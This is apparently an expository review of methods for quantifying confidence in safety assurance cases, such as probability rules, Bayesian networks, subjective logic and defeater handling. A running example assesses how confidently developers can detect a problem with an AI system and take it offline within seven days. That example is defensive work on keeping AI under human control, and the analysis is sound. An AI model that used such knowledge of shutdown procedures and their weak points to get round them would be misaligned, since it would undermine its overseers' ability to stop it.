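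The same mathematics can help a developer choose what evidence to collect next. If an assessor already has evidence E₁, new evidence E₂ multiplies their confidence by

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

This factor is large only if E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but much more likely if the claim is also true. Suppose an assessor has 50% confidence in Removal after an announced drill and is 95% sure that staff would pass another announced drill. Passing it can raise confidence to 53% at most (0.50 / 0.95). Now suppose the assessor gives staff only a 60% chance of passing an unannounced drill, but thinks they would certainly pass if Removal is true. Passing that drill raises confidence to 83% (0.50 / 0.60).

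#### Measured claims and useful claims

Strong evidence for one claim may be poor evidence for a similar one, so Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about what people measured from a claim about what the measurement means. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These figures covered only planes that survived, so they did not show that the fuselage needed more armour. Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage were not coming back, and advised putting the armour where there were no bullet holes.

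For Removal, the measured claim is that staff took the system offline within a day during the drill. The useful claim is that they will do so in an emergency. Once an assessor accepts that the evidence is strong enough, they set the confirmation measure aside and carry this figure upwards:

confidence in useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in side-claim

In the shutdown example, this is 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 has no fixed threshold for how strong evidence must be, so assessors must set one for each system.

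### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two rules for combining several subclaims and a side-claim. The product rule multiplies the confidence figures:

conf(parent) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

This is correct if the parent claim is true exactly when all its components are true, and the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule is more cautious. If the parent claim is false, at least one component must be false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts:

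doubt(parent) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, where each d = 1 − c

Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this rule, but the rule holds however the components are related. It is the Fréchet lower bound on the probability that several claims are all true. The upper bound is the confidence in the weakest claim. For two claims at 90% and 80%, the bounds are 70% and 80%, and the product is 72%. An assessor who knows nothing about how the claims are related can justify only the range between the bounds.

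The two rules nearly agree when doubts are small and few. Four components at 99% confidence each give about 96% under either rule, while six at 90% give 53% under the product rule and 40% under the sum of doubts. Confidence falls quickly under both rules as the argument grows. If each claim rests on four components and the argument has four levels, there are 256 components at the bottom. Even if each has 99% confidence, the product rule gives less than 8% confidence in the top claim, and the sum of doubts gives zero.

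#### The 99.3% result

Barrett and colleagues worked backwards, starting with a target of 95% confidence that the AI system is offline within seven days. Their argument has seven components: the evidence and a side-claim for each of detection, revision and removal, plus the side-claim about delays between them. If every component gets the same confidence p, the two rules require

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

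7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929.

Either way, each component needs about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, especially for judgements about the future, such as whether executives would follow the emergency protocol. They also note that these components are only a small part of a much larger case. With 100 components, the product rule would require about 99.95% for each.

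Some of this pessimism is justified. If seven things must all go right and can fail independently, an assessor should be much less confident that all of them will go right than that any one will. But the same people and budget may be behind several components, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all seven always fail together, 95% confidence in each gives 95% confidence overall.

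More seriously, the product rule can give a better argument a lower score. DO-178C requires both high-level and low-level requirements for the three strictest levels of aircraft software, but only high-level ones for Level D. The low-level requirements split one large step in the argument into two smaller ones. Engineers generally find this more convincing, but under the product rule any doubt about the extra step lowers confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by hand with an adjustment factor, which Barrett and colleagues criticise as subjective and hard to reproduce.

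### Choosing a formula by how the subclaims relate

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. In their new method, the assessor first works out how the subclaims support the parent claim. Each subclaim rules out some of the ways the parent claim could be false, and the formula depends on how much the subclaims overlap.

#### Diverse subclaims: multiply the doubts

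Suppose a developer uses both testing and static analysis (examining program code without running it) to show that software contains no unreachable code. The two methods work differently, so one may catch what the other misses. If they are independent, the parent claim is in doubt only where both leave a doubt:

doubt(parent) = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

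The assessor then multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, as with every formula in the method. Here the side-claim is that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. At 90% confidence, the result is just under 90%, lower than the 95% from testing alone. That seems too harsh, because the developer still has the testing even if the two methods overlap completely. Allowing for this gives 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% ≈ 99%.

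#### Partitioned subclaims: take a weighted average

Subclaims may instead cover separate circumstances, such as different hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is

0.60 × 90% + 0.30 × 95% + 0.10 × 80% = 90.5%.

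With 99% confidence that the list is complete and doesn't overlap, the final figure is 89.6%.

How an assessor should combine confidence in subclaims depends on what the parent claim covers. Suppose they are 90% confident that a shutdown would succeed on a weekday and 60% confident for a weekend. For one emergency on an unknown day, the weighted average is about 81%. But if the claim is that the developer will meet the deadline on *every* day, both subclaims must be true, and confidence can't exceed 60%. Safety claims often cover every hazard, so an average can easily be too high.

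#### Contained subclaims: take the maximum

If one subclaim rules out everything that another does, the weaker one adds nothing, and confidence in the parent claim is the larger of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see little reason to write such an argument. Taking the larger figure is useful mainly as a cautious estimate for diverse subclaims when nobody can justify assuming independence. Two subclaims with 49% confidence each give the parent claim 74% if they are independent, 49% if they overlap completely, and 98% if they don't overlap at all.

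#### Cumulative subclaims: use a conditional chain

When every subclaim is necessary and later ones depend on earlier ones, the assessor multiplies conditional probabilities:

conf(parent) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × P(C₃ | C₁ and C₂)

This is the product rule without the assumption of independence.

#### The same inputs, from 0.55 to 0.997

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. For the chain, they also assume that confidence in the second subclaim is 0.89 if the first is true, and that confidence in the third is 0.95 if the first two are true.

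| Formula | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All are needed, and nothing is known about how they are related | 0.55 |
| Product | All are needed and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | All are needed and they build on one another | 0.761 |
| Simple average | Separate circumstances with equal weights | 0.85 |
| Weighted average (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Separate circumstances with different weights | 0.865 |
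| Maximum | One subclaim covers everything the others do | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | Each rules out doubts independently | 0.997 |

Doubt in the top claim ranges from 45% down to 0.3% across the table, a 150-fold difference, even though the evidence and the confidence in each subclaim stay the same. The choice of formula can therefore matter far more than whether an expert says 85% or 90%, and the reasons for that choice need as much scrutiny as the numbers. The diagram alone can't show which formula to use, because three boxes under one claim could fit any of the seven rows.

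#### Why "and" in the logic but not in the arithmetic?

Assurance 2.0 requires *all* the subclaims to be true before the parent claim counts as supported, even when the subclaims are diverse. Multiplying doubts looks more like an argument in which *any* subclaim would be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this difference because the logical assessment and the confidence calculation have different purposes. In the logical assessment, reviewers check that every part of the argument is sound, so a developer can't excuse a faulty test by pointing to the static analysis. The confidence calculation comes afterwards and estimates how likely the parent claim is to be false anyway, which would require both testing and static analysis to have missed the problem.

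This is reasonable, but it can make the two assessments differ sharply. If someone finds a fault in the testing, the parent claim goes from 99.5% confidence to unsupported, even though the static analysis alone still justifies 90% confidence.

### The shutdown example

If we leave aside the open defeater about commercial pressure, the doubts about detection, revision and removal are 52%, 19% and 44%. They add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero confidence. Zero is a lower bound that applies when we know nothing about how the subclaims are related, and doesn't mean that the shutdown will certainly fail.

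Bloomfield and Rushby treat the subclaims as cumulative:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 21.8%

The chain fits because all three activities have to succeed in the same emergency, and each starts where the last one ends. Fast removal is no help if nobody has noticed the attack, so the subclaims aren't diverse. They aren't partitioned either, because they don't describe alternative circumstances. Multiplying the doubts would give 95.7%, but it would repeat DF-QuAD's mistake of treating each support as enough by itself.

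The 21.8% also leaves out the side-claim that there are no delays between activities. Including it at 80% confidence lowers the result to 17.4%. Barrett and colleagues included it in their own product, which they rounded to 0.2.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the chain exact in this case because the subclaims are already conditional. Revision, for example, has to happen within five days of detection. But this wording only sets the start of the five-day period. The chain requires the assessor's confidence in revision assuming the detection claim is true, which may not be 81%. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may support all three activities. An assessor who learned that monitoring worked well might think better of the whole organisation and raise revision to 90% and removal to 75%. The chain would then give 32%.

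An assessor can also use different formulas at different levels. Suppose an outside party can switch the system off too, with 50% confidence that it would act in time, and its failures are independent of the developer's. These are diverse ways to achieve removal, so their doubts multiply, and doubt about removal falls to 0.44 × 0.50 = 22%. Confidence in the whole chain becomes 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.78 ≈ 30%. The improvement is modest because confidence in detection is still the lowest of the three.

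### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent relationships between claims that are too complicated for these formulas. It is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. For each node, an assessor supplies a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes it directly depends on. Software then calculates how information about one node should change belief in the others.

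Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with software testing. Engineers write a specification, then use it to build both the system and the test oracle, which judges whether each test passed. A mistake in the specification can therefore cause a fault in the system and also stop the oracle from noticing it. Their network includes a check on how testable the specification is. They describe their probabilities as "plucked from the air":

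| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| Specification is correct | 99% |
| Testability is rated high | 95% if the specification is correct, 20% if not |
| System is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| Oracle is correct, given a correct specification | 99% if testability is high, 70% if low |
| Oracle is correct, given an incorrect specification | 2% if testability is high, 1% if low |
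| Correct system passes its tests | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
| Incorrect system passes its tests | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

They then compare testing the system regardless of testability with testing it only if testability is high:

| Result | No requirement | High testability required |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect system passes | 33.1% | 13.3% |
| A correct system passes | 98.5% | 99.5% |
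| The system is correct, given that it passed | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| The system is correct, given that it failed | 59.2% | 36.3% |

Without the requirement for high testability, a pass raises confidence only from the 98.5% implied by the inputs to 99.5%. A third of incorrect systems would also pass, and Good's measure is only 0.47. Requiring high testability raises the measure to 0.87. Developers could therefore learn more from their tests by improving the specification first, which isn't obvious from the confidence figures alone.

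The published results don't quite follow from the published inputs. They match a network in which an incorrect system has an 86% chance of passing with a bad oracle, instead of the published 30%. With 30%, incorrect systems would pass about 14% of the time without the requirement and 8% with it. The requirement still helps, but the original tests look much less weak than in the published results.

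Bloomfield and Rushby also assess the same example as an ordinary argument. They average 97% for the test results, 99% for the specification and 92% for the oracle to get 96%. But under their own method, averaging is for separate circumstances, and here all three parts are necessary. Multiplying the three figures would give 88%. If they can pick a doubtful formula in a small example of their own method, other assessors probably will too.

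### Do two lines of argument multiply the doubts?

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) use a Bayesian network to study an argument with two "legs", or separate lines of support. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg is 4,602 tests without a failure. The other is formal verification, a mathematical check that the program matches its specification.

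The legs look very different, but both can fail because of a wrong specification. Verification would then prove that the program does the wrong thing correctly, and the test oracle would probably contain the same mistake. Littlewood and Wright calculate the remaining doubt for several sets of beliefs about the specification and the oracle. In both examples below, the expert thinks there is a 10% chance that both are wrong:

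| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both would be wrong if the mistakes were unrelated | 4% | 17.5% |
| Doubt after verification alone | 12% | 12% |
| Doubt after testing alone | 7.4% | 12% |
| Doubt after both | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Result of simply multiplying the doubts | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In example B, the second leg cuts doubt by almost two thirds, but the expert believes the two mistakes are *less* likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. (Littlewood and Wright describe the relationship as positive, but their probabilities make it negative.) That belief is hard to justify, because engineers normally derive the oracle from the specification. In example A, which is more realistic, adding verification to testing removes only about a sixth of the doubt, and an engineer who multiplied the doubts would report a figure seven times too low.

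Multiplying the two doubts also counts the expert's belief before seeing any evidence twice, because the doubt after each leg already includes it. If we make the mistakes in example A unrelated and change nothing else, the same equations give a doubt of 3.2%, still well above 0.9%.

The same problem affects the rule for diverse subclaims. Suppose an assessor starts with 20% doubt that software is free of unreachable code. Testing alone would reduce this to 5%, and static analysis alone to 10%. If the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, Bayes' theorem gives a combined doubt of about 2.3%, whereas multiplying the two doubts gives 0.5%. For evidence that is independent in this way, assessors should add Good's measures instead.

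#### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases where a perfect test result makes an expert less confident. In one, the expert's confidence in the claim starts at 99.6% and drops to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure.

This happens because the expert expected a good system, not a perfect one. Their initial beliefs imply about seven failures in that many tests, so seeing none makes them suspect that the oracle is missing failures. The probability that both the specification and the oracle are wrong rises from 0.4% to 33%, and a system built from a wrong specification is more likely to be unsafe.

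A successful second leg can also slightly reduce confidence when mistakes in the specification and oracle are very strongly related. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce this result. The formulas in the December 2025 method cannot produce it, because in them higher confidence in a subclaim never lowers confidence in the parent claim.

### Why can't software read the network off the argument?

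In 2011, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a way to turn a safety case into a Bayesian network automatically. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, the method draws an arrow from each claim to its parent, so the network has the same shape as the argument. It also adds nodes for whether the argument is sufficient, the context is appropriate and any remaining gaps are acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the argument lacks the arrows that matter most. In the testing example, the correctness of the specification and of the oracle are separate subclaims, with no line between them. The network needs an arrow from the specification to the oracle because engineers use the specification to build the oracle. The argument shows only which claims support which. Software can't recover the causal links from the diagram, so a person who knows how the system was built has to add them. In Bloomfield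 and Rushby's view, the automatic method therefore has the complexity of Bayesian networks without their main advantage, the ability to show how subclaims depend on one another.

An automatically generated network could still be a useful first draft if engineers then added the missing arrows. In the shutdown example, they would need to add a node for the quality of the developer's safety team, with arrows to detection, revision and removal. The argument has no such node because nobody is claiming that the team is good.

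Networks also take more work. The testing example needs 13 probabilities, compared with three for the average, and each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the size of a node's table. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates the effort of three methods using data from published case studies. Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory, another way to combine evidence, require more effort on average than the third method, Certus, but Certus requires the most complex decisions in the worst case.

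Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the simple formulas by default and a network only for steps where the subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways. They suggest that engineers can usually identify these steps by sketching the network, before assigning any probabilities.

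## How can ignorance and unanswered defeaters enter the calculation?

The product rule, the weighted average and most Bayesian networks take a single probability for each claim, so they treat two equal probabilities alike even if one is based on far more evidence. Suppose two assessors both think there is a 50% chance that the outside party will switch the system off in time in its next drill. The first has watched a hundred drills, fifty of which succeeded, while the second has never seen one. Another successful drill should barely change the first assessor's estimate but could change the second's a lot, and a decision-maker would want to know this before paying for more drills.

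Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues point out in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (2025) that a number doesn't show how anyone arrived at it. A reader also needs to know how strong the knowledge behind it is, and this information disappears once the number enters a calculation. Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic are meant to preserve it by recording ignorance separately. Defeaters are harder to handle, because engineers disagree about whether an unanswered defeater should lower a confidence figure or suspend it.

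### Belief and plausibility

In Dempster–Shafer theory, an assessor can give some probability to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a noisy sensor looking at a signal light that may be red, yellow or green. To use invented values, the assessor might assign 0.5 to red, 0.1 to yellow, 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.1 to "any of the three". These portions, called masses, add up to 1.

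Belief in a statement is the total mass that guarantees it. Belief in red is 0.5, and belief in "red or yellow" is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9. A statement's plausibility is one minus the belief in its negation. Belief in "yellow or green" is 0.1, so the plausibility of red is 0.9.

A safety claim is either true or false. An assessor with no evidence puts all the mass on "true or false", which gives the claim a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance, so it is small when evidence is plentiful but evenly balanced and both values are close to 0.5.

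Assessors can combine independent sources with Dempster's rule, which multiplies their masses, discards contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. Critics have questioned this rule, and researchers have proposed many alternatives. Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of alternatives as a sign that the details are unsettled.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, represents an assessor's view of a claim as an opinion (b, d, u, a):

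- b is belief that the claim is true.
- d is disbelief, or belief that it is false.
- u is uncertainty, the part the assessor commits to neither side.
- a is the base rate, the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence.

The first three add up to 1. An assessor can calculate them from r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and a fixed number W, called the prior weight. If N is the total of all three, then

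b = r/N, d = s/N and u = W/N.

The prior weight controls how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty, and is usually 2 for a true-or-false claim. To turn an opinion into a single probability, the assessor shares out the uncertainty according to the base rate:

expected value = b + a × u.

Suppose staff have taken the system offline in time in eight drills out of eight. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, belief is 8/10 = 0.8, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 2/10 = 0.2. The expected value is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Other records can give the same expected value with a very different opinion:

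| Successes and failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 89 and 9 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible success rate is. Its two parameters are α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W, and its mean equals the opinion's expected value. Eight successes and no failures give α = 9 and β = 1, while 89 successes and nine failures give α = 90 and β = 10. Both curves have a mean of 0.9, but the first gives a 13% chance that the true success rate is below 80%, and the second only about 0.3%.

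The base rate still matters when evidence is scarce. If the assessor had started with a base rate of a = 0.1 instead of 0.5, eight successes would give an expected value of 0.82. Subjective logic represents ignorance explicitly, but anyone who needs a single number still has to choose a base rate to account for that ignorance.

The 0.9 is only the probability that the next drill succeeds, if that drill is like the first eight. It doesn't account for commercial pressure, which was absent from all eight.

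### An operator for each kind of step

To carry opinions up to the top claim, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, assign an operator from subjective logic to each relation in a GSN diagram:

| Relation | Operator |
|---|---|
| Evidence or a subclaim supports a claim | Conditional deduction |
| All the subclaims are needed | Multiplication |
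| Any one subclaim is enough | Co-multiplication |
| Independent sources support the same claim | Cumulative fusion |
| Overlapping sources support the same claim | Averaging fusion |
| A claim depends on an assumption | Conditional deduction, or leave the claim conditional |

Conditional deduction needs two further opinions about the claim, one if its support is true and one if its support is false. Together they record how good the inference is. For Removal, an assessor would have to say how likely staff are to act in time in an emergency after a successful drill and after a failed one.

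Herd and colleagues try this on a small argument with three pieces of evidence. In every step, a true premise gives the conclusion a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while a false premise gives it full disbelief. If nothing is known about the evidence, the top claim is completely uncertain. Complete belief in the evidence gives the top claim a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14, and this uncertainty comes entirely from the steps. In a mixed case, beliefs in the evidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give the top claim a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

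One of the claims has no evidence in any of these scenarios. This doesn't change the confidence in the claim above it, because that claim already has another source of support, and fusing an opinion with complete ignorance leaves the opinion unchanged. If the argument had needed both sources, the missing evidence would have made the claim above them much more uncertain.

The choice of operator matters as much here as the choice of formula does for ordinary probabilities. Suppose two observers report on the same eight successful drills. Cumulative fusion counts them as sixteen and raises belief from 0.80 to 0.89, while averaging fusion correctly leaves it at 0.80. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that multiplication and cumulative fusion assume independent evidence, and that engineers often violate this assumption, for example when several measurements rely on the same dataset. They also note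 that larger arguments require assessors to supply more conditional opinions.

### Updating an opinion while the system runs

A safety case can go out of date after deployment. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) update opinions using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold and is attached to a claim. They tested the method in a driving simulator, on a component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. A video frame counts as a violation if the component misses at least half the cones in range. A monitor counts the violations in each group of ten frames and turns the count into an opinion.

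The update first uses cumulative fusion to add the new evidence to the existing opinion. A second step, called a "refuting challenger", then moves some belief into disbelief in proportion to the violations and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

Without the second step, new counts would simply be added to the old ones, and belief would change too slowly. In tests before deployment, the component had detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%. Adding seven good frames and three violations would reduce it only to 95.5%. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want a violation to have an immediate effect, since it may mean that the claim no longer holds. In one simulated scene, the component missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, and belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered.

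This is a sensible design for an alarm, but a penalty chosen to get people's attention makes the result harder to interpret as a probability. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues acknowledge that their update is not Bayesian. They also assume successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when a car is driving past the same row of cones.

A more basic problem is that the starting figure of 95.6% is almost exactly the share of cones the component detected, so it doesn't measure confidence that the component is good enough. The test results would make it almost certain that the component meets a requirement to detect 90% of cones, and almost certain that it fails a requirement to detect 99%, but the opinion would be the same in both cases. An assessor could avoid this by using the beta distribution to calculate the probability that the detection rate exceeds the requirement.

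### Methods that let an open defeater lower the figure

In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported. Barrett and colleagues call confidence figures for those claims meaningless until someone resolves the defeater, but other methods calculate a figure while defeaters are still open.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method by Cyra and Górski in which assessors state their belief, disbelief and uncertainty about each piece of evidence. The method converts these into Dempster–Shafer belief and plausibility, then carries them up the argument using a different rule for each of four kinds of step. Counter-evidence can remain in the finished case and count against its claims. The result is a rating on a 24-point verbal scale that combines a decision about the claim with confidence in that decision.

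The refuting challenger comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues, who added defeaters to subjective logic in 2025. In *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, fortiss describes a software tool that uses a simpler approach from Duan and colleagues. It labels each claim with the number of defeaters ruled out, such as 15 out of 29, and calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the defeaters. This risks turning a Baconian score into the kind of probability that Goodenough and colleagues said it was not.

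#### Diemert's rules for defeaters

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) sets out what any such calculation should do. It uses "belief" for a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), where 0.5 means complete uncertainty. Unlike an opinion, this single number can't distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence.

Engineers may read a defeater in three ways. Suppose a claim has no support of its own and faces one defeater, which the developers then refute. On the eliminative reading, refuting the defeater increases belief in the claim, possibly to full belief. On the deductive reading, refuting it only removes the doubt it raised, so confidence in the claim returns to 0.5. On the strict reading, any unresolved defeater completely defeats the claim, however unlikely that defeater is.

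Diemert and colleagues published twelve rules in 2024, and the dissertation drops one as redundant. The main ones are:

- Adding a credible defeater lowers belief in the claim.
- When a defeater becomes more believable, belief in the claim falls or stays the same. When it becomes less believable, belief in the claim rises or stays the same.
- A claim can have full belief only if the developers have resolved all its defeaters.
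- Assessors can say how much a defeater matters separately from how likely it is to be true.
- Assessors can give an unresolved defeater a value, which then counts in the calculation.

The other rules cover evidence against a defeater, splitting a defeater into smaller ones, and marking resolved defeaters in the diagram. The rules are reasonable, but they specify only the direction of each change. A method could follow all of them and still let a fatal defeater reduce belief by only a tiny amount.

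#### The cruise-control example

Diemert applies the rules to a Bayesian network for a car's adaptive cruise control. The top claim is that the system doesn't make the car less safe while it is disengaged.

| Claim or defeater | Belief | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Defeater: the hardware interlock could fail | 0.20 | A failure analysis with a belief of 0.60 counts against it |
| The interlock blocks signals from the system | 0.80 | 1 − 0.20 |
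| The software sends no requests | 0.56 | 0.80 for a code inspection × 0.70, because inspection alone isn't enough |
| The system doesn't request braking or engine torque | 0.70 | (1 − 0.5 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.44) |
| Open defeater: the system affects the car in some unintended way | 0.20 | Assessor's judgement |
| The system can affect the car only through braking or torque | 0.80 | 1 − 0.20 |
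| Top claim | 0.67 | 0.70 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.20) |

The weights of 0.5 and 0.2 represent how much damage a false subclaim would do. Diemert interprets the result of 0.67 as moderate belief.

This result is worrying for two reasons. Nobody has provided any evidence that the system can affect the car only through braking or torque, yet that claim gets 0.80 purely because the assessor thinks the defeater is unlikely. Diemert also chose the deductive reading for this method, and on that reading the claim shouldn't get more than 0.5.

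The open defeater also has very little effect. If it were certainly true, belief in the top claim would fall only to 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56. The top claim would still be rated more likely true than false, even though the system was known to affect the car in ways nobody intended. For defeaters that nobody has assessed, Diemert recommends a cautious default of 1, or 0.5 as a more practical alternative. Here, a default of 1 would give the top claim 0.56, and a default of 0.5 would give it 0.63.

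Diemert also cautions that belief falls quickly in large arguments unless engineers choose the weights carefully, and that the weights are hard to interpret. An earlier version of the example gave a value of 0.39.

#### Certus

As an alternative to exact numbers, *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets assessors express confidence in words. It defines grades such as "low" and "high" as fuzzy sets, which are sets that a value can partly belong to. In its example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 belong fully to "high", and values from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.8 to 0.9 belong partly. These definitions avoid the confusion over a phrase like "fair chance", provided that everyone knows them. Using grades also makes it less likely that someone will read 0.93 confidence as a 7% chance of system failure. However, a grade as broad as "high" is too imprecise for a decision-maker to apply a rule such as "deploy at 95%".

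Engineers use a simple programming language to write a rule for each step. For example, they might specify that a code inspection can't raise a claim above "low", however good the inspection is. Before calculating anything, Certus checks that these rules comply with the twelve rules for defeaters.

The dissertation applies Certus to a simplified version of the cruise-control argument, with the failure analysis rated "certain", the code inspection "very high" and the open defeater "low". The top claim comes out as "sceptical", on the negative side of uncertain, although the evidence is better than in the Bayesian network that gave 0.67. The difference is largely because the Certus rules follow the deductive reading. The claim about braking and torque has no evidence, so it can't rise above "uncertain", and the open defeater lowers it to "sceptical". The rule for the top claim then takes the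 lower of the values for its two subclaims.

### Lower the figure or suspend it?

Bloomfield and Rushby object to evidential methods such as Cyra and Górski's mainly because these methods check whether the argument is sound, examine objections and measure strength all at once. Strong evidence in one part of the argument can then hide a broken step in another. Diemert's method is a Bayesian network, but the cruise-control example has the same weakness, since belief in the top claim stays above one half even when a serious defeater is certainly true.

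A defender could fairly reply that the problem comes from the weight of 0.2. With a weight of 1, a true defeater would reduce belief in the top claim to zero. Diemert also lets engineers use the strict reading wherever they want, which has much the same effect as Assurance 2.0. But this reply relies on engineers choosing the right weights, and an executive who sees only "0.67" can't tell whether they did.

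The best argument against suspending the figure is that it leaves a decision-maker with nothing to base a decision on while doubts are open. They can wait before deployment, but if someone finds a new defeater in the case for a system that thousands of people already use, an executive has to decide that night whether to withdraw it. The label "unsupported" doesn't distinguish a defeater with a 1% chance of being true from one with a 60% chance. For this kind of continuous assurance, Diemert requires a method to always be able to produce a confidence level from the available inputs, ideally automatically.

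Bloomfield and Rushby could answer that "unsupported" is useful information, because it means the safety case no longer justifies running the system. In Assurance 2.0, once developers have assessed a doubt and accepted it as residual, they can either ignore it or include in the calculation their confidence that it will have no impact. Diemert's method lets an assessor assign a number to a doubt without first showing that the risk is small enough to accept.

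Hafver and colleagues' approach resembles Assurance 2.0 but uses no probabilities. They label each claim true, false or uncertain, and use the first two labels only when the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods behind it are sound. If the evidence falls short, developers may still assume a claim is true if they can reliably enforce it or notice when it fails. In an example about software that finds cracks in photographs, the top claim is uncertain because experts might see more cracks in person. Hafver and colleagues would not accept the argument until someone resolved that doubt.

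Hafver and colleagues also treat side-claims differently from subclaims. If a side-claim is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain, regardless of its subclaims. They mention that this could be turned into a probability by giving the parent claim a 50% chance whenever the side-claim fails. For Removal, this would give 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 71%, compared with 56% from the product rule. The extra 15 points come entirely from ignorance about what happens if the drill was unrepresentative. Hafver and colleagues warn against the calculation because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports.

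Suspending the figure is the safer rule for approving a new system, because it prevents a developer from offsetting a serious doubt with good results elsewhere. For a system already in use, it would be more helpful to report two figures, one for each way the defeater might turn out, because an executive can learn more from them than from their average. In the shutdown example, confidence in the seven-day claim is about 20% if the developers refute the worry about commercial pressure, and close to zero if they find that staff would ignore the protocol.

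### Which defeater should developers investigate first?

Developers rarely have time to investigate every defeater at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with those that challenge a reasoning step, then those that would require the biggest changes to the system or the argument if they proved correct. This avoids spending weeks on a detail that a later redesign makes irrelevant. They rank the rest with a score:

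score = (W₁ × probability + W₂ × impact) / (W₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the developers will sustain the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if they refuted it. Effort is a relative estimate between 0 and 1, and the W's are weights that each team chooses. Barrett and colleagues apply this to two defeaters in the shutdown example, with hypothetical values and all the weights set to 1:

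| | Attacks may go undetected for weeks | Staff may not follow the protocol under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 (from 0.17 to 0.25) | 0.03 (from 0.17 to 0.20) |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The developers would therefore investigate detection first. This seems right, but the formula could easily produce a bad ranking in other cases because it *adds* probability and impact. A wrong date on the drill report might have a probability of 0.9, no impact and an effort of 0.6, which would give it a score of 1.5 and put it at the top of the list. Multiplying probability by impact would give it a score of zero and keep the other two in the same order. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impact values are much smaller than the probabilities, and recommend testing how far the ranking depends on the weights.

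The measure of impact is also flawed, because the starting figure of 17% ignores both defeaters, although the developers think each is more likely than not to be correct. Considering only the detection defeater, if refuting it would give 25% confidence and sustaining it would give almost none, current confidence should be about 0.25 × 25% ≈ 6%. Refuting it would then raise confidence by 19 points instead of 8.

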